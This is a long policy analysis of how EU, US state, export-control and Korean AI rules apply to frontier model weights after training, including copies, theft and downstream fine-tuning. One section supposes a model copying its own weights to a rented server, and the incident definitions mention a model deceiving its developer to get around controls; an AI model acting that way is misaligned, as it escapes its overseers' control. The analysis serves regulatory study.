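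Because the laws look at the previous year's revenue, a company can become a large frontier developer without changing any of its models. Suppose M2's developer earns $300 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027. On 1 January 2028 it becomes a large frontier developer and needs a framework that covers M2, whose training ended long before. Being bought by a richer company would have the same effect, since affiliates' revenue counts. If revenue falls back below the threshold, the heavier duties no longer apply, even though M2 is just as capable.

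Before it was amended, New York's RAISE Act covered a model only if its training had also cost more than $100 million in compute, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. At today's prices, nearly any training run above 10^26 operations would cost more than that. As computing gets cheaper, though, the cost test would have excluded more and more models trained above 10^26. The revenue test that replaced it does not exclude models this way, so the number of small frontier developers should grow.

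### Releases, incidents and later changes

The transparency report is due before or when a company deploys a new frontier model. It includes the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. To "deploy" a model means to let a third party use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. Publishing weights for download plainly counts as deployment, but giving a model to an outside tester does not. Illinois extends that exception to outside researchers.

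A company owes another report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. This is the clearest point at which the state laws attach a new duty to old weights, but none of the three defines the term. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial, so each writes its own test. If M2's developer improves the model with another 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, a 5% increase in compute, it might or might not owe a new report under its framework. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer can choose a loose test at the start. Small frontier developers need no framework, so they don't have to write a definition at all.

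Under the EU's lifecycle duty, the developer would have to reassess M2's risks after the same improvement even if it released nothing. Under US state law, specific events trigger most duties, so a small developer whose model has had no incidents has little to do between releases.

A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" that concerns one of its models, and the laws set no end date for this duty. Such an incident may be harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, or death or injury caused by loss of control over a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. It may also be a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days from discovery to report. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the company has enough facts to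 reasonably believe an incident has occurred. All three states require the developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The developer of an open-weight model may not find out about an incident, which is also a problem under the EU Act.

SB 53 has no special timetable for models that predate it. Its definition of a developer covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no cut-off date. A company that released such a model in mid-2025 owes no transparency report for that release, because the report would have been due at release, before the law took effect. But since January 2026 the company has had to report incidents involving the model, and if the company is large, its framework must cover the model as well as newer ones. The EU, by contrast, gave developers of older models until August 2027 to comply.

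Maximum penalties are small next to the cost of training. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, according to *California's SB 53* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. It contrasts this with an earlier proposal that would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. M2 would cost $240 million to $1.1 billion to train on the earlier estimates, so 10% would be $24 million to $110 million. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The EU's ceiling for a company with $500 million in revenue is about €15 million.

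California's law at least allows for its threshold becoming outdated. Under section 22757.14, which the AI-law database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Those criteria favour something like compute. The department can only recommend, and changing the threshold would take another act of the legislature. Legislators also warn in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose serious catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

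### New York and Illinois want a filing

New York and Illinois go further than California in a way that matters for old models. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois has the same rule, but developers file with its emergency management agency. Both rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and both states charge the companies for the cost of running the scheme.

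This duty differs from the transparency report because of the word "operate." A large company that trained a frontier model in 2025 and still runs it on January 1, 2027 needs a statement, even if it has trained and released nothing since. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. The listed items don't include its models, their training compute or their risks. A company without a statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

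New York requires the statement to be renewed every two years and Illinois every year. Both also require renewal if the information changes materially or the frontier model changes owners. No other trigger in the three laws depends on a change of owner, and this one doesn't fit the rest of the text. Suppose M2's developer sells the model to a bank. The bank has never trained a frontier model, so it isn't a frontier developer and has no statement to renew. The seller is still a frontier developer because it trained M2, but it no longer has the model. The clause is easy to apply only when the buyer is also a large frontier developer. The penalty clauses don't resolve this. They refer to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines.

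New York's law is also unusual in covering frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A company with no office in New York could publish weights elsewhere and come under the law because a copy is running on a machine in Manhattan. Academic research at the state's accredited colleges is exempt.

Illinois adds the strongest check of the three. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company and has access to the unredacted versions of its published documents. It reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

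The developer must also keep the full report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", a rare case of a duty whose length depends on the life of the model. It is hard to know when deployment ends for a model with open weights. Since deploying means making the model available, deployment could end when the developer takes down its download page, even though copies continue to circulate.

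In Illinois, the duty to publish a framework also begins in 2028, but the transparency report requirement has no start date of its own and so applies from 2027. For a year, large developers will have to summarise assessments carried out under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require, though most will already have one for California.

Different events after training therefore bring different duties in each state:

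| What happens after training | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a substantially modified version | New transparency report | New transparency report | New transparency report, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| A critical safety incident occurs | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| The developer passes $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework and other large-developer duties | The same, and a disclosure statement | The same, and yearly audits |
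| Ownership of the model changes | No filing | Renewed disclosure statement | Renewed disclosure statement |
| Time passes (large developers) | Yearly framework review | The same, and a new statement every two years | The same, and a new statement and audit every year |

How long these laws will stand is uncertain. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Meanwhile, more states are considering similar bills, and Congress has begun to debate its own.

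### The rules side by side

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Companies whose systems exceed it must assess and reduce risks across those systems' lifecycles. The threshold is in an enforcement decree, which the government can change without parliament's approval.

| Rule | What is counted | Who is bound | When | For what |
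|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, including the provider's later training | Providers that market the model in the Union, whatever their size | Notice within two weeks of knowing, then throughout the model's lifecycle | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data; clusters of 10^20 per second | Companies developing such models; anyone holding such a cluster | From the planning stage, on an ongoing basis | Reports to the Commerce Department |
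| Commerce proposal of 2024 (not made final) | More than 10^26 operations in a training run; clusters above 10^20 per second | US persons and companies | Every quarter, up to six months ahead, lapsing after seven quarters without activity | Notices, and answers to the bureau's questions |
| Executive Order 14409 | No compute; a classified test of cyber ability | Nobody, since taking part is voluntary | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Government access to the model |
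| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later training | Whoever trains the model, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Since 1 January 2026, chiefly at each new or substantially modified release | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a framework and summaries of internal-use risk |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | From 1 January 2027; filing renewed every two years or on sale of the model | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement |
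| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Same as California | From 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028; filing renewed yearly or on sale | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, cumulative | AI businesses above the line | Since January 2026, across the system's lifecycle | Risk assessment and reduction |

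## When existing weights are copied, hosted or run by someone else

The examples in this section involve unchanged copies of M. Suppose the developer made M available for download in the EU in September 2025, so its duties as provider began immediately. A repository then stores a copy, a cloud company sells access to one, and another company builds one into a product. In two variations, the developer keeps the weights private, but a thief steals a copy or the model copies its own weights out. M is too small for the three American state laws, so examples involving those laws use the larger M2 instead.

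| Who has the copy | What the holder owes in the EU | What the holder owes under the three state laws | What the original developer still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Nothing for the model | Nothing | All the duties of a provider or frontier developer |
| Cloud company | Normally nothing for the model | Nothing, unless it is a frontier developer itself | The same, including reports of incidents on the cloud company's machines |
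| Product maker | Duties for its product, and for M too if the developer has excluded the EU market | Nothing | The same, and in the EU also information for the product maker |
| Thief | Nothing under AI law | Nothing | A report of the theft in the EU; in the states, only if someone is hurt or killed |
| AI system running itself | Nothing, since it is not a legal person | Nothing | A report in the EU; in the states, only in some cases |

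### A repository

Under paragraph 51 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that develops a model and uploads it to an online repository run by someone else is the model's provider. The repository neither develops the model nor markets it under its own name.

The same goes for a stranger who copies M from one repository to another, since M is already on the Union market. If a consortium publishes a model that many people built for it, the coordinator is usually the provider, so a volunteer who contributed code would not normally share the provider's duties.

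A developer's duties for a smaller model can depend on where it hosts the model. Consider a general-purpose model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below the systemic-risk threshold. If the developer uploads it to a public repository under a free and open-source licence, along with its architecture and instructions for use, the developer doesn't have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, but still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If the developer instead offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there, the European Commission regards that as making money from the model, and the developer loses the exemption.

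In the United States, a repository that has never trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer, and none of the three state laws makes it check whether M2's developer published the transparency report that was due at release. The repository is probably the party best placed to count downloads of M2 or to remove the most popular copy. Neither the state laws nor the EU's rules for models require it to do either. (The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, so a repository may have duties under other EU laws.)

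### A cloud company

A cloud company runs M on its own machines and charges customers for each answer. The European Commission gives cloud services as one example of placing a model on the market, but again only if the model is new to the Union. M is already on the Union market, so the cloud company is not its provider. It can sell access to thousands of customers without testing M or reporting incidents. M's developer must track serious incidents on those machines, although the cloud company has the logs and the guidelines don't require it to share them.

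In the American states, a cloud company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations has no duties. But several large cloud companies train such models themselves, and a frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it "deploys" a new frontier model. Read literally, "deploys" could include selling access to a model another company trained. M2's developer will usually have published a report already, so a court might well decide that M2 was no longer new. New York and Illinois also forbid a large frontier developer to "operate" a frontier model without a disclosure statement on file, but such a company needs one for its own models anyway.

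Executive Order 14110 came closer to regulating the customers who run models. Its best-known cloud provision concerned foreign customers who train large models, but section 4.2(d) in the Federal Register directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify the identity of every foreign person who opened an account. The resellers would have recorded names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses used for access. The rules would have covered any account, whatever its use, so a foreigner who rented two servers to run M would have been on record.

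Ansari explains why it is hard to extend duties of this kind from training models to running them. The same cloud companies handle both, but training customers are few, large and easy to identify, and their jobs last for weeks. A running model receives huge numbers of requests, often from other software. Monitoring these requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording that a company has rented 10,000 chips.

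### How many chips a copy needs

An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so M's 800-gigabyte file fills the memory of ten. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so someone running M would use two servers, or 16 chips, leaving 480 gigabytes for the text M is processing. If the holder rounds the weights from two bytes to one byte each, usually with a small loss of quality, M fits on a single server.

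The 100,000 chips that made a cluster reportable under Executive Order 14110 would be enough to run 6,250 copies of M at once.

Someone running an open-weight model larger than M would still not reach a threshold set to catch the training of frontier models. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion weights, which would fill 13 H100s at one byte each. Even a model with a hundred times as many weights as M would need only about 1,000 chips to hold them at two bytes each, and the leading open-weight models of 2026 are far smaller than that.

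Running a copy also takes few operations compared with the training run. M performs about two operations per weight for each token it produces, or 8×10^11. If the 16 chips run at 10% of their peak speed, they perform 1.6×10^15 useful operations per second and produce 2,000 tokens per second, shared among all users. The 10% is a guess, but a reasonable one because the chips spend much of their time moving data. That is about 5×10^22 operations a year, a thousandth of what M's training took. A thousand copies would match the training run in a year, using 16,000 chips, or 16% of the order's threshold. A company could therefore use more computation to run M than its developer used to train it and never have a cluster to report.

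In November 2026 the American government set a much lower threshold for some customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips, or transfer them abroad, if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau wants to limit computing power that could be used for "training or running" advanced models.

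The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 of these chips would reach the threshold.

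| | Chips of 10^15 operations per second | Copies of M, at 16 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | 16 | 1 |
| Threshold in the November 2026 export rule | 750 | 46 |
| The cluster that trained M | 10,000 | 625 |
| Reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 | 100,000 | 6,250 |

Before November, American export controls didn't cover this kind of service. The bureau had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Under the new rule, a data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it later starts to serve such customers above the threshold. Morrison Foerster adds that networked data centres count together if they work as one, and that the rule applies to whoever now holds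 the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already provided such services must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

A Chinese company may therefore still download M for free and run a few dozen copies on rented chips in, say, Malaysia. At 50 copies, the data centre operator needs a licence. This requirement does not depend on which model the customer runs or how much computation went into training it.

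### A company that builds M into a product

A software company in Lyon downloads M and builds it into a tool that sorts job applications. Under paragraph 57 of the European Commission's guidelines, M's developer remains the provider of the model, while the company in Lyon may be the provider of an AI system, a separate category with its own rules under the AI Act.

Those rules depend on what the system is for. Sorting job applications is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so from December 2027 the company must, among other things, manage risks, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee the tool. If the tool also chats with applicants, the company already has to make clear that they are talking to a machine. All these duties would be the same if the company had built the tool on a model a thousand times smaller than M, because they don't depend on the threshold.

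M's developer must give the company the information it needs to build on the model, and must keep that information up to date. If the developer fails to do so, the company can lodge a reasoned complaint with the AI Office under Article 89(2). The company would be entitled to less information if it had chosen a smaller model under a free and open-source licence, because developers of such models owe integrators no documentation beyond what they publish.

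#### Models from outside the Union

A developer can owe the EU's full set of duties because of what a customer did, even if it has not itself supplied the model in the EU. Suppose M's developer gives the file only to customers in Japan, and one of them builds it into an app and sells the app in Europe. The European Commission then treats M as having reached the Union market along with the app, and M's developer as the model's provider. The developer may not hear about this for some time.

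The developer can prevent this by excluding the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distributing and using the model in the Union, and building it into systems meant for the Union. If a customer goes ahead anyway, the customer becomes the provider of M and would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess its systemic risks and publish a summary of training data that it has probably never seen. Those duties would give most companies a good reason to pick another model.

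The guidelines don't specify what form the exclusion must take, so it is unclear whether one sentence in a licence is enough when anyone in Europe can still download the file. Paragraph 59 covers only a company that builds the excluded model into a system. It would not obviously cover a cloud company that sold Europeans access to M without building it into a system, although the reasoning behind the paragraph would seem to apply just as well.

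In the United States, the three frontier laws put no duties on a company that builds M2 into a product, since it has trained nothing. General law still applies, as it did before Executive Order 14110 and after the order ended. The order stated that new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations", and gave consumer protection and fraud as examples (Federal Register).

### Whether any duty attaches to running a model

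The Lyon company's duties are a useful test of Ansari's finding that the EU's threshold, Executive Order 14110 and the British code are all "silent" on inference. The finding holds for the thresholds and the obligations they trigger, which are what Ansari surveyed. But the AI Act also has rules for AI systems, and these apply to models in use, whatever their size. Ansari partly allows for this, citing work that concludes the Act covers AI systems inside companies with only narrow exceptions, but considers the duties at inference undeveloped.

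Two American developments also fall outside the survey. The state laws require a large frontier developer to report regularly to the state on catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, a duty that applies to running models. The export rule of November 2026, published two months after Ansari's paper, limits the computing power that some customers can rent, including for inference.

The existing rules on running models depend on the product's purpose, who the customer is, or whether the person running the model also trained it. M's capability alone doesn't create duties for an unrelated party that runs it. If the company in Lyon used M to search for software flaws instead of job candidates, and sold the results to businesses, it would probably have fewer duties under the AI Act, since that is not obviously one of the listed high-risk uses. Duties under these laws also don't depend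 on how much computing power a holder gives M for each answer, although more of it can make the same weights more capable.

### A thief

Now suppose that M's developer never published the weights and sells access through a chatbot, and that someone breaks in and copies the file.

In the EU, the developer must report the theft to the AI Office even if nobody has come to harm. Under paragraph 103 of the European Commission's guidelines, a serious security breach is reportable in itself because it bears on the developer's duties to reduce risk and protect the model. Most other malfunctions are reportable only if they lead, directly or indirectly, to harms that the Act lists, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer's other duties continue after the theft, and the developer must take into account that a criminal now runs M without the chatbot's filters.

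The state laws are much narrower. The theft of M2's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If M2's developer learns in March that someone has copied the file, and nobody has been hurt, the reporting deadline does not start. It may start in September, if the thief uses M2 to injure someone and the developer learns of it. By then the authorities have lost six months when they might have been looking for the thief. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Requiring developers to report a stolen model even when there is no known victim looks like an obvious first step.

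The thief has no duties under any of these laws. The thief did not develop the model, so does not fit the EU's definition of a provider, even when selling access to M under a new name. M's developer is a provider only because it had already put M on the market as a chatbot. If someone stole and published a model that its developer had used only for research, then on a literal reading the model would be available across the Union without a provider. Criminal law would apply to the theft, but nobody would have to evaluate the model or assess its risks.

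#### Reports on who has the weights

Executive Order 14110 was unusual in directly addressing who possessed model weights. Section 4.2(a), as printed in the Federal Register, required companies developing the most powerful models to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the physical and digital measures that protected them. The duty was ongoing, so a company would have had to tell the government when a cloud partner received a copy, and presumably when someone stole one.

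The duty applied only to developers, whereas the order's cluster rule applied to anyone who had a cluster. Someone who obtained a copy of M2 therefore did not have to report it, although a buyer of 100,000 chips had to report those. This makes little difference when a developer keeps its model on a few servers and knows where the copies are. The developer of an open-weight model could only have reported that anyone might have a copy.

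### The export control on weights

For 22 months, until November 2026, American law also contained a duty that applied to anyone who held the file, though the government never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) added the weights of the most advanced AI models to the list of goods under export control, as item 4E091. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the item covered models whose developers had used more than 10^26 operations in training and had not published the weights. Anyone exporting such weights to any country, sending them on from there or transferring them within a country needed a licence. M was below the compute threshold, but M2 would have been covered for as long as its developer kept the weights private.

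The rule also covered later transfers, so it bound holders of the weights as well as developers. A company in Singapore with a lawful copy of M2 couldn't simply have handed it to another company there. The rule also applied to weights trained abroad on advanced chips under American control, and it still applied if the holder fine-tuned or compressed the weights. A cloud company that helped a customer from outside a list of favoured countries train such a model was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export it.

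Companies from the favoured countries could receive weights in most of the world without a licence if they stored them securely. Among other conditions, they had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through any interface to the weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the whole file within six months, the interface could allow only a narrow, well-defined kind of access. An 800-gigabyte file would take about six months to extract at 50 kilobytes per second.

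The control had two large gaps, one of which was remote use. The conditions for approved data-centre operators did not bar them from selling access to a model or renting out chips for inference, and the bureau would have changed that only if it also restricted computing resources inside the United States. So a foreign customer could use M2 as much as it liked, as long as the weights stayed where they were.

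The other was publication, since the control didn't cover open weights. The bureau added that nothing in the conditions for approved operators should prevent anyone from intentionally publishing a model. A company needed a licence to send M2 to one customer in Brazil but not to publish it online for everybody. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that weights were also exempt if their training had taken fewer operations than that of the most advanced published model, so the threshold could rise. If a rival had published a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, M2, at 2×10^26, would have dropped out of the control, as would every copy of it. Someone who trained an open-weight model much further could come back under the control. It makes little sense to guard a model when a stronger one is free, but this exemption made the duty depend on what other companies did with other models.

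The rule imposing this control took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. That same May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. On 12 May 2026, the GAO decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the original rule was still legally in effect, which would mean that exporters of weights were bound by a rule the department had said it would not enforce.

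That ended on 19 November 2026, when the bureau formally rescinded the rule in the same document that introduced the new controls on data centres. Morrison Foerster confirms that entry 4E091 has been removed. Other export controls may still apply to a particular sale, for instance because of who the buyer is, but nothing has replaced the control on the weights themselves.

The bureau now controls access to the chips that run these models instead. Two months earlier, Khawam (2026) had argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish, and that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Access to large amounts of computing power is a plausible chokepoint, but a copy of M runs on 16 chips, so small users will always get past it.

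### A model that runs its own copy

Finally, suppose M is a private model again. While working for the developer, it copies its own weights to a rented server and starts running there. AI companies and regulators call this self-exfiltration.

If M copies itself to a rented server, its developer owes the same report in the EU as for a theft, because the European Commission puts "(self-)exfiltration" in the same category. The developer must also continue to assess and reduce M's risks. Nobody takes on duties for the new copy, because the AI Act defines a provider as a person, a public authority or some other body, and software is none of these. The cloud company that unknowingly rents out the server is in the same position as any other host. If the developer never marketed M, even its duty to report is doubtful, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models still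 in research.

Under the state laws, M2's escape is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the escape meets the laws' test for deceiving the developer. It would probably meet that test if M2 hid what it was doing, but might not if M2 simply used permission it already had to copy files, even though the developer would have lost control of the weights in both cases.

According to the Federal Register, until the government had written its own testing standards, companies reporting under Executive Order 14110 had to include the results of any tests they had run on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Companies that had not run such tests had no results to report.

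Hardware thresholds would not help find such a copy, because it needs the same 16 chips as any other, or eight if it compresses itself. That is about a fiftieth of the amount in the new export rule, which also applies only to customers with links to certain countries. The old identity checks for foreign cloud accounts might have produced a name, but quite possibly a false one.

### Ordering a recall

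The Commission can address a recall order under Article 93 only to a provider. If M is open-weight, its developer can close its own download page and service but can only ask others to delete their copies. The repository and the cloud company are not providers, so the Commission cannot use this article to make them comply, though a well-known company would probably comply anyway.

The developer may also have given up any legal means of insisting. To count as free and open-source under the AI Act, a licence must let people who receive a model pass it on, and the European Commission accepts only limited conditions, such as crediting the author. The Commission allows reasonable terms against uses that would seriously endanger public safety, and a developer could take legal action against someone who broke them. That would work against an identifiable company, one case at a time. M's developer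 gains no exemption from using such a licence, but many open-weight models come with one, and the Act exempts developers of smaller models from some duties if they use one.

Authorities can control products more easily than weights. National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, so if M proved dangerous they could act against the Lyon company's tool, whatever happened to the weights. If the developer had excluded the EU and the company had become M's provider, the Commission could address the recall to the company directly. Together, these powers could remove M from most of the legitimate European market, which would help because most people use AI through products rather than by running the weights themselves.

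These rules do little to control a private user who runs a model on two servers, and less to control someone who has stolen the weights. If the developer of a stolen model shuts down its service, paying customers lose access but the stolen copy keeps running.

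## When someone else trains the model further

Every copy of M so far has been exact, but anyone who has the weights can also train them further. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Most fine-tuning is light work by people who could never meet the duties of M's developer. But a rich company could also take M, spend tens of millions of dollars on more training and sell the result as its own. The European Commission distinguishes these cases by comparing the compute the newcomer adds with that of the original run. The American state laws add the operations together, but it is unclear whose operations they mean.

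### The one-third criterion

Recital 97 of the AI Act recognises that someone may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act has no rule for when that person becomes a provider. The European Commission supplied one in paragraphs 60 to 71 of its guidelines. A downstream modifier is someone other than the original developer who alters a model. They become the provider of the altered version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicator of such a difference is that the modifier's training compute exceeds a third of the original model's. For M, a third is about 1.7×10^25 FLOP.

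The European Commission's guidelines call this criterion "indicative", so a modifier could presumably become a provider with less compute. Its FAQ, however, says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third, which sounds like a fixed limit. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's note, follows the guidelines and treats compute as one possible sign among others of a significant change. That is probably the better reading, since the guidelines are the fuller text and contain the test that the number is a proxy for.

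There is some doubt about whether modifiers can be providers. Article 25, the Act's main article on changing roles, has a rule for people who modify high-risk systems but none for people who modify general-purpose models. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, rejects the reading that only original providers have duties. It gives the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech. Under that reading, the organisation would have no provider duties and the original provider often wouldn't know about the change, so nobody would have to assess the resulting model. The example supports the Commission's decision to cover modifiers, but it also counts against the one-third criterion, because such fine-tuning needs far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

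#### Why a share and not a fixed amount

The Commission chose a relative figure because training on each extra token takes more compute when a model has more weights. The number of weights cancels out in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, so training M on another D′ tokens uses D′/D of the original compute. For ordinary training on text, a third of M's compute is therefore enough for about 7 trillion tokens, a third of the 21 trillion that M's developer used. A model with a tenth of M's weights, trained on the same data, would have the same limit in tokens.

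The Commission's other reasons are that it expects a modifier who uses that much compute to change the model enough that authorities and product makers need fresh documentation, and to use enough new data for copyright to matter. For a model with systemic risk, it also thinks the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change. This implies that M's developer is supposed to foresee the changes other people can make to M with less compute.

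The Commission thinks that few modifications currently exceed the one-third threshold and calls the criterion forward-looking. In the Commission's earlier draft, the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk.

#### When the original compute is unknown

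A modifier may not know how much compute went into the original model. If it can't be expected to know and can't estimate the figure either, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- for a model with systemic risk, a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP;
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP.

Both fallbacks can be much stricter than the normal criterion. For M, the first is under 7% of the original compute. The second can be a much smaller share. Someone modifying a model of 9×10^24 FLOP would normally have a limit of 3×10^24 FLOP, but a modifier who can't find out the original figure has a limit of 3.3×10^22 FLOP, about a ninetieth of that. At the prices used earlier, that much compute costs roughly $40,000 to $190,000, which plenty of medium-sized companies could spend on a fine-tuning project.

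The modifier has no right to the missing compute figure. The European Commission's FAQ lists computational resources among the things a provider must document for the authorities. Its list for companies that build on the model includes the architecture, the number of weights and the training data, but not compute. M's developer can therefore withhold the figure from modifiers, who then all face the stricter limit.

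### What a new provider owes

When a modifier becomes a provider, its technical documentation covers only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. A company that trained M on another 8 trillion tokens would describe those tokens, leaving M's developer to describe the first 21 trillion.

The duties for systemic risk are heavier. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will exceed the one-third threshold, and must then meet all four duties of Article 55. The guidelines don't limit these duties to the modification. The AI Office's draft explicitly required the modifier to assess the whole model again, using whatever it could learn about the original.

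A modifier could object that Recital 109 limits a modifier's obligations to the modification and makes no exception for the risk duties. But the modification would be hard to assess alone. A dangerous ability might come from M's earlier training on chemistry combined with the modifier's extra training, and testing either part separately wouldn't find it.

M's developer remains the provider of the original, so there are two providers, each responsible for its own version. Their deadlines may differ. Meta has until August 2027 to bring Llama 3.1-405B into compliance, but a company that used more than 1.3×10^25 FLOP to train the same weights further and released the result today would probably have to comply at once, because the extra time covers later changes only if the model's own provider makes them.

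### Four modified models

#### A company that uses 30%

Suppose a company in Milan trains M further with 1.5×10^25 FLOP, at a cost of $18 million to $84 million on the earlier estimates. That is 30% of M's compute, so the criterion does not make the company a provider. If it had used the same compute to train a new model from scratch, it would have exceeded 10^25 FLOP and owed every duty for models with systemic risk, even though the new model would almost certainly have been weaker than the improved M.

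Paragraph 121 of the guidelines makes this result look odder. If a developer starts a training run from existing weights instead of random numbers, the compute that produced those weights counts towards the new model's total, which would put the Milan company's model at 6.5×10^25 FLOP. But only a provider has to calculate this total, and the company can reply that it isn't a provider under paragraphs 60 to 63.

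The Commission might answer that the company has developed a new model from M's weights, rather than modified M, and is therefore a provider in the ordinary way. The guidelines don't define the boundary between modifying a model and developing a new one from its weights, and technically the two can be the same act.

The Milan company is also relying on the compute figure that M's developer reported. Within the 30% margin that the Commission allows, the developer might in good faith have reported 5.0×10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 4.4×10^25. The one-third threshold would then be 1.47×10^25 FLOP, and the Milan company would have exceeded it without knowing.

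#### The same company without M's figure

Now suppose that M's developer has never published its compute. The Milan company knows that M has 400 billion weights but not how many tokens the developer used, so it can't use the formula. Estimates from test scores, like Epoch AI's, are far too rough for the Commission's 30% margin. The fallback of 3.3×10^24 therefore applies, and the company has used more than four times that amount. It must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for models with systemic risk.

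The weights and the extra training are the same as before, but the company could escape the duties by persuading M's developer to tell it one number. This gives modifiers a good reason to ask for the number, but knowing it doesn't change how dangerous the model is.

#### Three companies in turn

A company in Vienna trains M further with a quarter of M's compute, 1.25×10^25 FLOP, and publishes the weights. A company in Porto does the same to the Vienna version, and one in Riga does the same to Porto's. The final model has had 8.75×10^25 FLOP of training, 75% more than M. None of the three companies is a provider, although a single company that had done all the further training would have used more than twice the compute needed to become one.

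It isn't clear what "the original model" means in a chain like this. If it always means M, each company has used 25%. If it means the version each company received, including its inherited compute, the limit rises with each step, and Porto has used 20% and Riga about 17%. Eight companies in succession could then each add just under a third and raise the total almost tenfold, since (4/3)^8 is about 10, without any of them meeting the criterion.

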